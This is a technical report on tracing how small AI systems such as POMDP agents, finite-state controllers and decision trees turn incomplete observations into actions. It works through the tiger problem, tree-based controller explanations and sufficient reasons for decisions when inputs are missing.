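# Tracing How Small AI Systems Get from Incomplete Observations to Actions

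## What it means to trace a decision made from incomplete observations

Tracing a decision means reconstructing how a system got from its inputs to one of its actions. This is easy for a lamp that switches on when its light sensor's reading falls below a set level, because the reading and the level explain why the lamp is on. It is harder for most systems that act over time. A robot that sees a corridor may be on any of several floors with identical corridors, and a card-playing program never receives its opponent's hand as an input. Each works from a partial observation, which is an input that does not fully determine the system's situation. To act well, each has to combine that input with something it kept from earlier, so explaining its action requires tracing both.

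In this report, a route is the sequence of internal states and computations that leads from a system's inputs to one of its actions. A trace is a description or record of the route that an evaluator, such as an engineer, auditor or researcher, can inspect. Traceability means that somebody can obtain a trace and check it. Nobody can yet follow a whole route in a model with billions of parameters, but people sometimes can in a small system, so small systems are useful for learning what a correct trace looks like and how tracing goes wrong.

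### Where the word comes from

Traceability began as a term in systems and software engineering, where it referred to links between documents. SEBoK's *Traceability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, reproduces a 1998 definition about relationships between "products of the development process", such as a specification and the design that follows from it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a broader definition from the international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, under which traceability is the degree to which somebody can relate "two or more logical entities", especially where one precedes the other. The standard's examples are requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks, but an input and the action that follows it also fit the definition, so it can also apply to what happens inside a running system.

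Security engineers use "trace" for a different link, the one between an action and the entity on whose behalf the system took it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a principle called "accountability and traceability", numbered SA-8(22), in its catalogue of security controls. It requires that any security-relevant action be traceable to that entity. To make this possible, the system must identify the entity uniquely, record the sequence of actions, and protect the record against tampering. For a robot that opened the wrong door, such a trail would lead back only as far as the account that started the robot.

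Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a much wider requirement: establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar requirement, the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Some laws now require logs for this purpose.

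*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) examines how the engineers' version of tracing might apply to a neural network. It starts from ordinary safety-critical software, where a trace is typically just a comment above a function, giving the number of the requirement that the function implements. These comments help engineers find code that meets no requirement, which may add behaviour nobody wanted, and requirements that have no code, often because somebody forgot them.

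The practice does not work for neural networks. Engineers use a network when they cannot split a task, such as recognising obstacles in a street, into sub-tasks they could program by hand. So the detailed requirements a programmer would write code from do not exist, and the finished product is largely a list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software could link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl dismissed this as irrelevant in practice, since at the time nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron. They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead, by keeping every version of the network, linking each to the version before it, and recording the score by which it improved.

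Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a developer could get around their proposal by hiding the intermediate versions and presenting the last attempt as a lucky first one. The proposal also covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, so it leaves out networks that learn to act by trial and reward. The SAFECOMP conference on computer safety rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is fair, and it applies to development records in general, which can be complete and still contain nothing about what the network does with an input once it is running.

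The subject here is that missing piece, the internal route from input to action. It is one part of Kroll's first item, how the system worked, and doesn't include who built the system or whether they should have released it. Azarang distinguishes traceability, which concerns how things relate, from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted a step. Azarang is discussing software releases, but the distinction also applies to single actions, as an example below will show.

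### Acting when the input does not settle the situation

The standard model of this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with six parts. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. With only these four parts, the system would observe the true state at every step. To represent partial observability, the model adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′.

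"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The more distant past can still greatly affect what the system is able to infer.

What a system has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions and observations up to the present step:

hₜ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

A policy π is the rule, written or learned, that maps histories to actions, so that aₜ₊₁ = π(hₜ). Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, distinguish this observable history from the system trajectory, which lists the true states. People generally judge performance on the trajectory, but the policy can use only the observable history. An evaluator who works with a simulator has access to the true states, and can easily explain an action by a fact that the system never had.

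Histories keep growing, and a belief condenses them. A belief b gives each hidden state s a probability b(s), given the history. The word is a technical one and implies nothing about a mind. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to give the probability of s′ after the action, before taking the observation into account. The factor O then weights that probability by how likely the observation is if the state is s′. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to one.

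Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look exactly alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of one third on each plain square, moves east, and finds itself on a plain square. It can be on square 2 only if it started on square 1 and the move worked, which has probability ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.3. The probability that it started on square 4 and bumped into the end is also 0.3. It can be on square 1 if it started on square 1 or 2 and the move went the wrong way, which has probability ⅓ × 0.1 for each start, or about 0.067 in total. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. If the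 robot moves east again and finds another plain square, the beliefs become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, a considerable change even though the observation was the same.

If the belief is computed correctly, knowing more about past actions or observations would not improve the estimate of the present state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. An optimal policy can therefore choose actions from the belief alone.

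A person with the model and the history can calculate a belief, but what the machine itself carries from one step to the next is its memory state, m. This could be a belief, a counter, one node of a finite-state controller (a policy with a finite set of memory nodes), or the hidden vector of a recurrent neural network (a list of numbers that the network rewrites at each step). The machine follows mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ) and aₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ), where f updates the memory and g picks the action. Tracing a decision means finding m, f and g in the actual machine. The memory state may not contain the belief, or may contain it in a form that nobody would recognise.

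An evaluator can explain an action by the current observation alone when the policy has no memory, but such policies perform poorly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action, so it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. In practice, such robots tend to get trapped in loops, and adding some randomness to the choice helps a little. A policy with memory can take different actions after the same observation, so no rule about the observation alone can describe what the system does.

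### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem small enough to solve on paper. An agent (a system that acts) stands in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side otherwise. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

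Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in Bayes' rule reduces to the old belief. Write b for the probability that the tiger is on the left. After a growl on the left,

b′ = 0.85b ÷ (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

and after a growl on the right 0.85 and 0.15 trade places. Start at 0.50 and let the growls come left, right, left, left. The belief goes to 0.85, back to 0.50, up to 0.85 again and then to 0.97.

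Opening the right-hand door gives a reward of 10 with probability b and −100 with probability 1 − b, so its expected reward is 110b − 100. At a belief of 0.50, that is −45. At 0.85 it is −6.5, because the 15% chance of meeting the tiger still outweighs the likely reward. At 0.97 (0.9698 before rounding) it is about +6.7. If the agent had only one action left, it should open the door when b is above 0.90, because the expected reward is then higher than the −1 it would get for listening.

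The second growl cancelled the first exactly, and this is no accident of the numbers. In terms of odds, b ÷ (1 − b), each growl on the left multiplies by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, about 5.67, and each growl on the right divides by the same amount. After any sequence, then,

b ÷ (1 − b) = (0.85 ÷ 0.15)ⁿ

where n is the number of growls on the left minus the number on the right. Neither the order of the growls nor their total number affects the result. The net count n is all the memory the agent needs.

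The optimal long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed has this form: the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. Because the agent opens a door as soon as n reaches +2 or −2, n takes only five values, so five memory nodes with arrows between them can replace a belief that could in principle be any number from 0 to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues call this diagram a plan graph. To run it, the agent keeps track of its current node, takes the action written there, and follows the arrow that matches the next observation.

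Even this small amount of memory helps the agent a lot. An agent that used only the latest growl would pick the right door at most 85% of the time. It would lose at least 6.5 on average each time it opened a door, so its best policy would be to keep listening forever. Under the lead-by-two rule, the agent listens about 2.7 times on average before opening a door and gains about 6.7 on average from opening it. After subtracting the penalties for listening, its net gain is roughly 4 per door.

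The 0.90 threshold fails when the growl is less reliable. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved a version in which the growl is correct only 65% of the time, and there the optimal agent waits for a lead of five, although a lead of four already puts the belief at 0.92. With one action left, the agent should open the door at a lead of four, but with more steps ahead, it does better to listen again. An evaluator who proposed the rule "open when the belief passes 0.90" would predict every action of the first agent but would wrongly expect the second to open the door at a lead of four.

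### A log, an explanation and a trace

Suppose an evaluator arrives after the four growls and asks why the agent opened the right-hand door. A log of inputs and outputs would contain five entries: listened and heard left, listened and heard right, listened and heard left, listened and heard left, opened the right-hand door. The log is accurate, but it doesn't show which rule the agent followed. An agent that opens a door after two growls in a row on the same side would have produced the same log, as would one that waits for three growls on the left in total. To rule out the two-in-a-row agent, the evaluator needs another run, such as left, right, right. The two-in-a-row agent would then open the left-hand door, while the lead-by-two agent would listen again because the right is ahead by only one.

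Someone might instead explain the action afterwards by saying that the agent opened the right-hand door because the growl came from the left. But the growl also came from the left on the first and third occasions, and both times the agent kept listening. "The tiger was on the left" is a worse explanation because it cites a hidden state that was never among the agent's inputs. Explanations like these can happen to be correct, but a person or a language model can write them without examining the agent's computation.

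A trace of the route has the memory in it, step by step:

| Growl | Net count n | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Worth of opening the right-hand door | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| left | +1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| right | 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| left | +1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| left | +2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | open the right-hand door |

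The final action follows from the count, which started at 0, rose to 1 after the first growl, fell back to 0 after the second, and rose to 2 over the third and fourth. The rule is to open the right-hand door when the count reaches 2.

Whether the whole table belongs in the trace depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it runs the plan graph, its memory is a pointer to one of five nodes, and the number 0.97 appears nowhere inside the agent. The belief and the worth of opening then explain why the designers' rule is a good one, but the agent didn't use them to choose its action. If the agent runs Bayes' rule at every step, its memory state is the belief, and the count is the evaluator's shorthand. Fidelity is how closely a substitute model reproduces the original system's actions. The two agents open the same doors on every possible sequence of growls, so each is a substitute for the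 other with perfect fidelity. Faithfulness is stricter and requires a trace to describe the computation that produced the action. A description of the Bayes agent would correctly predict every action of the plan-graph agent, but it would not be a faithful trace of that agent.

A trace must be faithful, cover every step, and be something a person can follow. Testing faithfulness takes experiments as well as reading. Shortening the account above to "the last two growls came from the left" would leave out necessary steps. After right, left, left, the last two growls also came from the left, but the count is 1 and the agent listens. The early growls are part of the reason for the action even when they cancel out. A trace with five rows is easy to follow. For a recurrent network, a printout of every number at every step would be complete and could hardly be unfaithful, but nobody would learn anything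 from reading it. Shortening the printout until it makes sense can remove steps and introduce wrong explanations.

A trace can meet all three demands even when the action turns out badly. If the system's belief that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is 0.97, the tiger will still be behind the right-hand door about three times in a hundred. When the system opens the right-hand door in one of those cases, the result is fatal, but the trace matches the table above in every row. Azarang's distinction applies here. The trace shows how the action came about, but whether a 3% risk was acceptable depends on the rewards that somebody wrote into the problem.

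### What counts as small

For the purposes of tracing, a system is small when it has few enough states, units or parameters that people can examine the whole route from observations to action, or a complete part of it. Security engineers have long wanted this property. Under the NIST catalogue's principle of reduced complexity, a small and simple design is "more understandable, more analyzable, and less prone to error", and conclusions about its correctness deserve more confidence. NIST does not specify a size at which this stops being true.

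The size of a problem is a poor guide to the size of its controller. The tiger problem always has two states, but when the growl's reliability drops from 85% to 65%, the required lead rises from two to five and the count needs eleven values instead of five. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known bound on the size of the optimal plan graph based on the size of the problem. For some problems the exact solution has infinitely many pieces, and a solver can only approximate it. So an evaluator has to measure the size of the controller itself and can't assume that a system is readable because its task is a toy one.

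The systems people have traced range from controllers with three memory nodes, whose rules fit into a few sentences, to trained recurrent networks and small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models. An evaluator can follow a three-node controller's entire route from observations to action. In a transformer, even a small one, researchers usually try to fully examine only a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out one behaviour.

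## Small controllers whose rules can be read directly

The plan graph for the tiger problem is a finite-state controller, which consists only of rules for acting and for moving between nodes. An evaluator therefore only has to read the rules, though this is hard even for some controllers with very few nodes.

### Nodes, actions and transitions

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite-state controller by four items, (N, nᵢₙᵢₜ, δ, γ). N is a finite set of nodes, each of which is a memory state, and nᵢₙᵢₜ is the starting node. The transition function δ picks the next node, and the action function γ picks the action.

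In a Moore machine, the node alone determines the action, a = γ(n). The tiger plan graph is of this type. In a Mealy machine, the action depends on both the node and the current observation, a = γ(n, z). Each Mealy node therefore holds a complete memoryless policy, and the transitions determine when the controller switches policies. Mealy machines are generally smaller. For example, a robot that turns when it meets a wall and otherwise keeps driving needs one Mealy node but two Moore nodes, one for each action.

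A Mealy controller starts each step in a node n with a current observation z. It looks up the action a = γ(n, z) and carries it out, which changes the state of the world and produces a new observation z′. It then looks up the next node, n′ = δ(n, z, z′), and repeats the process with z′ as the current observation. In some versions, δ uses only one of the two observations.

Azeem and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a mouse must find cheese and avoid traps. The mouse senses only the walls around its cell, so cells with the same walls look the same to it. It can make seven observations: a trap, the cheese, and five wall patterns labelled blue, yellow, cyan, green and white. The mouse starts on a blue cell, but the maze has more than one.

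Two nodes are enough to solve the maze. In node n₀ the mouse goes up on blue and left on yellow or cyan. As soon as the next observation is green or white, the controller moves to node n₁, where the mouse goes right on green or yellow and down on white or blue. Here is the trace of one run:

| Node | Observation | Action | Next observation | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₀ | blue | up | green | n₁ |
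| n₁ | green | right | yellow | n₁ |
| n₁ | yellow | right | white | n₁ |
| n₁ | white | down | blue | n₁ |
| n₁ | blue | down | cheese | run ends |

The mouse goes up on the first blue cell and down on the second because the node has changed in between. The controller enters n₁ only after a green or white observation, so the full reason for the last move is that the cell looked blue and the mouse had already come across a green or white one. The node does not record which of the two colours it was, so that information played no part in the later moves, although it is in the log of the run.

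### How three nodes can be unreadable

The maze controller is readable because it has so few observations. In Azeem and colleagues' tables, each node needs one row for every observation γ must handle and one for every pair of current and next observations δ must handle. The number of possible observations grows quickly when each combines several readings, such as a position, a battery level and a few sensor values.

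One of their benchmark problems, *avoid*, has 8,584 possible observations in its larger version. The controller for it has only three nodes, but its tables have 634 action rows and 240,418 transition rows. Three nodes can have at most nine arrows, including those that loop back to the same node, so each arrow stands for more than 26,000 transition rows on average. A drawing of this controller would be small, but it would leave out nearly everything that determines the controller's behaviour.

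An evaluator could still trace a single run of the controller. Each step uses one action row and one transition row, and anyone can look them up and confirm that the controller followed them. But a row only records that this pair of observations led to this node. It doesn't show which reading in the observation mattered, or whether the controller would have switched if the battery had been slightly fuller. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare the row with thousands of others.

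### Replacing the tables with exact trees

Azeem and colleagues' remedy is to keep the nodes and rewrite both tables as decision trees. They call the result a DT-FSC. A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no conditions. A reader starts at the root and follows the branch for each answer until reaching a leaf, which holds an action or the name of the next node. Researchers had already used trees for the action rules of memoryless policies. The new part was using them for the switches between nodes, where the larger tables are.

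The method needs observations that consist of separate named features. In the maze these are seven yes-or-no variables, including CanGoLeft and CanGoDown. For each node, the algorithm builds one dataset from γ, pairing every observation with its action, and another from δ, pairing every input of the transition function with the next node. It then grows a tree from each dataset:

1. If every example in the set has the same label, make a leaf with that label and stop.
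2. Otherwise, find the condition that splits the set into the two purest parts.
3. Repeat the procedure on each part.

The measure of purity is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of examples with a given label and the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero when all the labels agree. A set of four examples, two labelled "right" and two labelled "down", has an entropy of 1 bit. A condition that separates the two labels leaves two parts with zero entropy. A condition that splits off only one of the "right" examples leaves a pure part and a mixed part of three, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits. The algorithm picks the condition with the lower total entropy, which here is the first.

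The tree grows until every leaf is pure, so it gives the same answer as the table for every row, and the policy performs exactly as well as before. In ordinary machine learning, a tree grown this far has probably memorised noise in its training data and will do poorly on new cases. Here the tree is meant to memorise its dataset, which is the complete table, so there are no new cases.

A DT-FSC has the same nodes as the original controller and moves between them at the same moments, so a trace of one is also a trace of the other. The counting agent and the Bayesian agent in the tiger problem match only in their actions. A DT-FSC can differ from the original controller when it receives an observation that the original tables do not cover because the model rules it out. A tree returns an answer for any input, so if a broken sensor produced such an observation, the controller would take an action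 that nobody had chosen for that case.

Trees also show which features a controller ignores. In the maze example, the variable CanGoUp appears in none of the trees, and Azeem and colleagues conclude that it plays no role in the decisions. The controller never needs to check it, but the wall above the mouse may still matter to the task, because the other walls may already indicate whether it is there. When two features always agree, the algorithm needs only one of them, and which one it keeps can be arbitrary.

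### How much smaller the rules become

Azeem and colleagues compared the number of rows in the tables with the number of nodes in the trees on two sets of problems. The first set has 11 problems in which the controller must reach its target with probability 1. On average (a geometric mean), the transition rules became 13.5 times smaller and the action rules 1.7 times smaller. The second set has 29 controllers that maximise a probability or a reward, and there the factors were 5.54 and 1.66. Five problems from the first set show how much the results vary:

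| Problem | Controller nodes | Action rows | Action tree nodes | Transition rows | Transition tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle (6×6) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| refuel (6×6) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| rocks | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| avoid (larger version) | 3 | 634 | 233 | 240,418 | 7,927 |
| intercept (first version) | 5 | 575 | 289 | 176,714 | 19,551 |

The averages slightly overstate how much the method reduces the tables. Three controllers in the second set have only one node, so every row of their transition tables gives the same answer and the whole table becomes one leaf. One of these tables has 4,912 rows, which counts as a 4,912-fold reduction even though a controller with one node has no transitions to explain. Without those three controllers, the average for transitions drops from 5.54 to about 3.8. In 7 of the 29 cases, the action trees save nothing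 because they have at least as many nodes as the table has rows. The same happens with *rocks* in the table above.

The method makes small controllers readable, but large ones can be too large for anyone to read even after they are made much smaller. The transition trees for *intercept*, for example, are nine times smaller than the table but still have 19,551 nodes.

Another trick works for controllers that a solver builds backwards from the target. The solver first finds a policy that wins from some observations, then a second policy that either wins or reaches an observation the first can handle, and so on, adding one node for each policy. A late node may therefore have to jump to any earlier one. With ten nodes, the trees may have to represent up to 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 jumps. Azeem and colleagues replace each long jump with a series of short ones. The controller steps back to the previous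 node, and if that node's entry for the observation is "skip", it steps back again without acting. This cuts the 45 jumps to 18, and they prove that the policy stays the same.

With skips, the average reduction on the first set rises from 13.5 to 16.37 for transitions and from 1.7 to 1.87 for actions. The gain is uneven, and for the second version of *intercept* the transition trees grow from 11,421 nodes to 14,157. Skips also make traces longer, because the controller can pass through several nodes between actions.

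### Going in circles

A smaller set of rules is only useful if it helps a reader understand the behaviour better. Azeem and colleagues tested this themselves on a few cases, of which Refuel is the most instructive. A rover has to cross a 6×6 grid from one corner to the opposite one without entering a bad cell or running out of fuel. It starts with eight units of fuel and uses one per move. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries it two cells instead of one. It can refuel at the starting corner, (1,1), and at (3,3).

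Azeem and colleagues could get no insight from the controller's tables, which have 50 action rows and 555 transition rows. Using the trees, which have 39 and 45 nodes, they could easily describe the rules completely in sentences. In the controller's first node, the rover goes south if it can't go north or west. Once it can go north, it goes east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and it refuels whenever it can. After the rover refuels at (3,3), the controller changes node, and the rover goes south and then east to the target.

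These sentences are accurate, but they don't yet explain the behaviour. A useful explanation would be "we are going in circles", which Azeem and colleagues had to work out by hand. The trees give a direction for each situation, so the circle only appears when somebody follows the directions one after another.

To see why the rover circles, we also have to reason about the grid. From (1,1), one move south and one move east will bring the rover to (3,3) only if it slips on both. Otherwise, it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. A failed loop uses at most five of its eight units of fuel, so the rover can keep trying until it succeeds. The trees contain none of this, because the controller doesn't represent slipping or the reason for the loop. That reason lies in the problem given to the solver, so even a complete and faithful trace of the controller would not include it.

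In *Obstacle*, another of their cases, a robot starts in one of four cells and can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Its policy is to go one step south, three steps west, three steps south, and then east until it reaches the exit. Each node's tree is a single leaf that gives a direction, so the explanation lies entirely in the order of the nodes, which works as a step counter.

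### Other ways to get a readable tree

Azeem and colleagues start from a controller that a solver has already computed, whereas *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) learns a tree with memory from records of what people did, in this case doctors ordering scans and prescribing antibiotics. At each visit, the tree takes in the patient's latest observations and a history vector, a short list of numbers carried over from the previous visit. These inputs lead to a leaf, which gives the predicted action, the next history vector and a forecast of the next observations.

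In the simplest version, which Pace and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each leaf holds one fixed history vector. After the first visit, the vector can therefore take only as many values as the tree has leaves, so the model is a finite-state controller with one node per leaf. This is not true of the more complex versions, where the new vector also depends on the old one. Pace and colleagues needed a more complex version for a simulated task whose rule was to treat anyone who had tested positive in the last three steps.

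Five practising clinicians rated how well they could understand several models of doctors' decisions about whether to order a brain scan for possible dementia. They gave POETREE 8.3 out of 10 and a recurrent neural network 0.3. A plain tree with no memory rated highest, at 9.3, but it was hardly better than chance at predicting what the doctors did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50, and POETREE's was 0.62. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small, and 0.62 is not a high score. A trace through POETREE's tree explains the tree's prediction, but it would be a stretch to treat it as an account of how the doctor decided.

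The tree that the clinicians read also differs from the one that training produces. At each branch, the trained tree weighs all the observations and the history together. To make it readable, Pace and colleagues fold the history into the threshold and keep only the observation with the largest weight. On the scan data, this reduced the share of correctly predicted actions from 77.6% to 74.7%, and adjusting the thresholds with the forecast observations raised it to 75.4%. The simplified tree shows that the threshold for a scan moved between two visits, but not what in the patient's history moved it. Clinicians in the survey also said that the history vector is hard to interpret.

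Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and map out what it is about to do. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for any policy, including a neural network, given a simulator of the task. The method samples many possible states from the current belief, simulates the policy's first action in each, and groups the results by the action the policy would take next. Each group becomes a branch, and the process repeats until a branch has too few samples or reaches a depth limit. The finished tree is a plan that shows the first action and the probabilities of the actions that may follow.

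To keep the tree small, the algorithm can drop rare actions and move their samples to the branch where the policy estimates the smallest loss. Mern and colleagues measured how this affected performance by making the system follow the tree. Performance dropped by 4.4% in a grid world with their standard settings and by 1.6% in a task of scheduling vaccination programmes across cities. With LIME, a common method that fits a simple linear model around one input, performance on the vaccination task dropped by 23.0%. Both tasks are fully observable. For a partially observed task, they built a tree for a neural network that uses unreliable alerts to defend computers against an intruder. According to the tree, the defender would mostly keep scanning one part of the computer network, and would clean a machine only after detecting malware on it.

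Such a tree is valid only from its starting belief, so the evaluator has to build a new one as the situation changes. It also contains nothing about the policy's memory, so even a tree that matched the policy's actions perfectly would not faithfully trace how the policy chooses them.

*Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) uses a tree whose conditions are about the belief itself. In a version of the tiger problem where listening is free, an agent that wants to be more certain has to listen more often, so a finite-state controller needs more nodes to keep count. A tree with five nodes is enough at any level of certainty because it only compares the belief with a threshold. The agent still has to keep count, but it does so by updating its belief at every step, outside the tree. A trace that started at the tree's root would leave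 out these updates.

Brázdil and colleagues learned their trees from simulated runs of a policy, so the trees are approximations, unlike a DT-FSC. In an 8×8 maze, the original policy filled a table of 537 entries and had an expected cost of about 21. The expected cost was about 26 for a 21-node tree, about 53 for a 5-node tree, and 954 for picking at random among the permitted actions, so a few decisions accounted for most of the improvement over random choice. But for a 5×5 maze, none of the three learning programs they tried produced a tree that ever reached the target. Whenever a tree recommended an action that could make the target unreachable, the agent ignored it and chose at random from a separate list of permitted actions, so the trace should also include that list.

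### Finding a controller to read

Azeem and colleagues start with a finished controller, which takes much longer to compute than to turn into trees. For their first set of problems, computing the policies took 94 minutes and turning them into trees took less than six. For the larger version of *avoid* alone, computing the policy took 79 minutes and producing the trees took 23 seconds.

These are small problems, and there is little hope in theory for a general solution. An optimal policy for a POMDP may need infinite memory, in which case no finite controller can match it. Azeem and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy is undecidable in most settings, so no algorithm can solve every instance. Brázdil and colleagues point out that an algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost of reaching a target when all costs are positive, but not in general when some are negative. Even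 deciding whether any policy reaches the target with probability 1 can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the plan graph for such a policy may also be exponentially large.

In practice, people settle for a finite controller that is good enough, which affects how an evaluator should read it. Azeem and colleagues' least toy-like example is a four-node controller for diagnosing and treating heart disease. Its first rules make medical sense. It begins with an electrocardiogram and considers an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. In later nodes, it chooses between treatments at random, with fixed probabilities, because the solver explored only part of the problem and filled in the rest with randomised actions. An evaluator would therefore find no clinical reason behind those probabilities.

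## Decision paths when an input is missing

The trees in Azeem and colleagues' controllers always receive a complete observation, even when it leaves much of the world hidden. In practice, a value that the model needs for one of its tests can be missing because a sensor failed or nobody ordered a patient's scan. How the system handles the missing value affects both its action and what a trace of that action means.

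### The tests on a path

A path through a decision tree lists the tests the program made and their outcomes, from the root to the leaf that holds the action. A complete input follows exactly one path, so people often treat the path as the explanation of the action.

A robot might have one obstacle sensor at the front and one at the rear. Its decision tree tests the front sensor first, and the robot stops if that sensor fires. If the front sensor is silent, the tree tests the rear one. The robot stops if the rear sensor fires and goes if it doesn't.

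Suppose the front sensor is silent and the rear sensor fires. The path "front silent, rear fires, stop" accurately records what the program did, but the front test is redundant because the robot stops whenever the rear sensor fires. Now suppose the front reading is missing. The program can't get past the root, so there is no path to record, even though the rear reading is enough to determine that the robot should stop.

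What settles an action is a sufficient reason: a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, and that contains nothing superfluous. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call this an abductive explanation. Take an input v for which the model κ gives the output c. A set X of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

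and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside X also meets this condition. These are the possible cases for the robot when the rear sensor works:

| Front | Rear | Path | Action the inputs settle | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | front fires | stop | front fires; or rear fires |
| fires | silent | front fires | stop | front fires |
| silent | fires | front silent, rear fires | stop | rear fires |
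| silent | silent | front silent, rear silent | go | both silent |
| missing | fires | none | stop | rear fires |
| missing | silent | none | not settled | none |

When both sensors fire, there are two sufficient reasons, and the path contains only the one whose test comes first.

### How often paths contain redundant tests

Izza and colleagues proved that for some functions, every decision tree contains redundant tests, so redundancy doesn't always mean a tree was badly built. Their example is a larger version of the robot's rule, with an output of 1 if any of m yes-or-no inputs is 1. Whichever input the tree tests first, a 1 means the output is 1, and a 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer input. If only the last input tested is 1, the path therefore includes all m tests, even though that input alone is a sufficient reason for the output. The robot's tree is the case m = 2, so testing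 the rear sensor first would only move the redundant test to another path.

Izza and colleagues then counted the paths with redundant tests in trees that two learning programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, built from public datasets. The average share was 32.1% for Interpretable AI and 46.9% for ITI. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, it was between 55% and 75%. One of those trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards. A path in it tests five squares, but an x in both the bottom-right and top-right corners fixes the output for all eight combinations of the other three. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) points out that even a textbook tree with just two tests, for telling crosses from circles, has a redundant test on one of its three paths.

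The algorithm removes redundant inputs quickly. It drops one input at a time and walks the tree again, following both branches wherever it meets a dropped input. If it can reach a leaf with a different output, it puts the input back. For "front silent, rear fires", it can drop the front sensor because every leaf it can still reach is "stop". If it then drops the rear sensor too, it can reach a "go" leaf, so it puts the rear sensor back. Processing a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds with one learning program and 0.29 seconds with the other. No remaining input can be dropped without allowing a different output, but a different sufficient reason might use fewer inputs. Finding the one with the fewest is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

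Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That condition matters because, in a tree with at most six levels, a redundant path often has only one or two surplus tests and is still easy to follow. The objection is much stronger for large trees. In one, a path had a length of 40 even though five or six inputs were enough.

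A sufficient reason also can't replace the path as a faithful trace of what the program did, because a tree that tested the rear sensor first would have the same sufficient reasons. An evaluator still needs both, because the sufficient reason shows which steps in the path mattered.

### Acting without the missing value

A system doesn't need a missing input if the observed ones already determine the action. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact by removing the order of the tests. Its method combines all the paths that lead to the same output into a logical formula and simplifies it. The robot's "stop" paths, "front fires" and "front silent and rear fires", simplify to "front fires or rear fires". The "go" path becomes "front silent and rear silent". The program then fills in the observed inputs and checks whether either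 formula is already true.

McTavish and colleagues proved that this form gives an answer exactly when every way of completing the input leads to the same output. When it does, there is no need to fill in the gap, because any estimate would produce the same action. They tested the method on trees of depth three for four datasets, deleting each value with a probability of 50%. The formulas gave an answer in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. But they deleted the values independently of one another. If the robot's two sensors share a cable, both readings will disappear together and the formula won't help.

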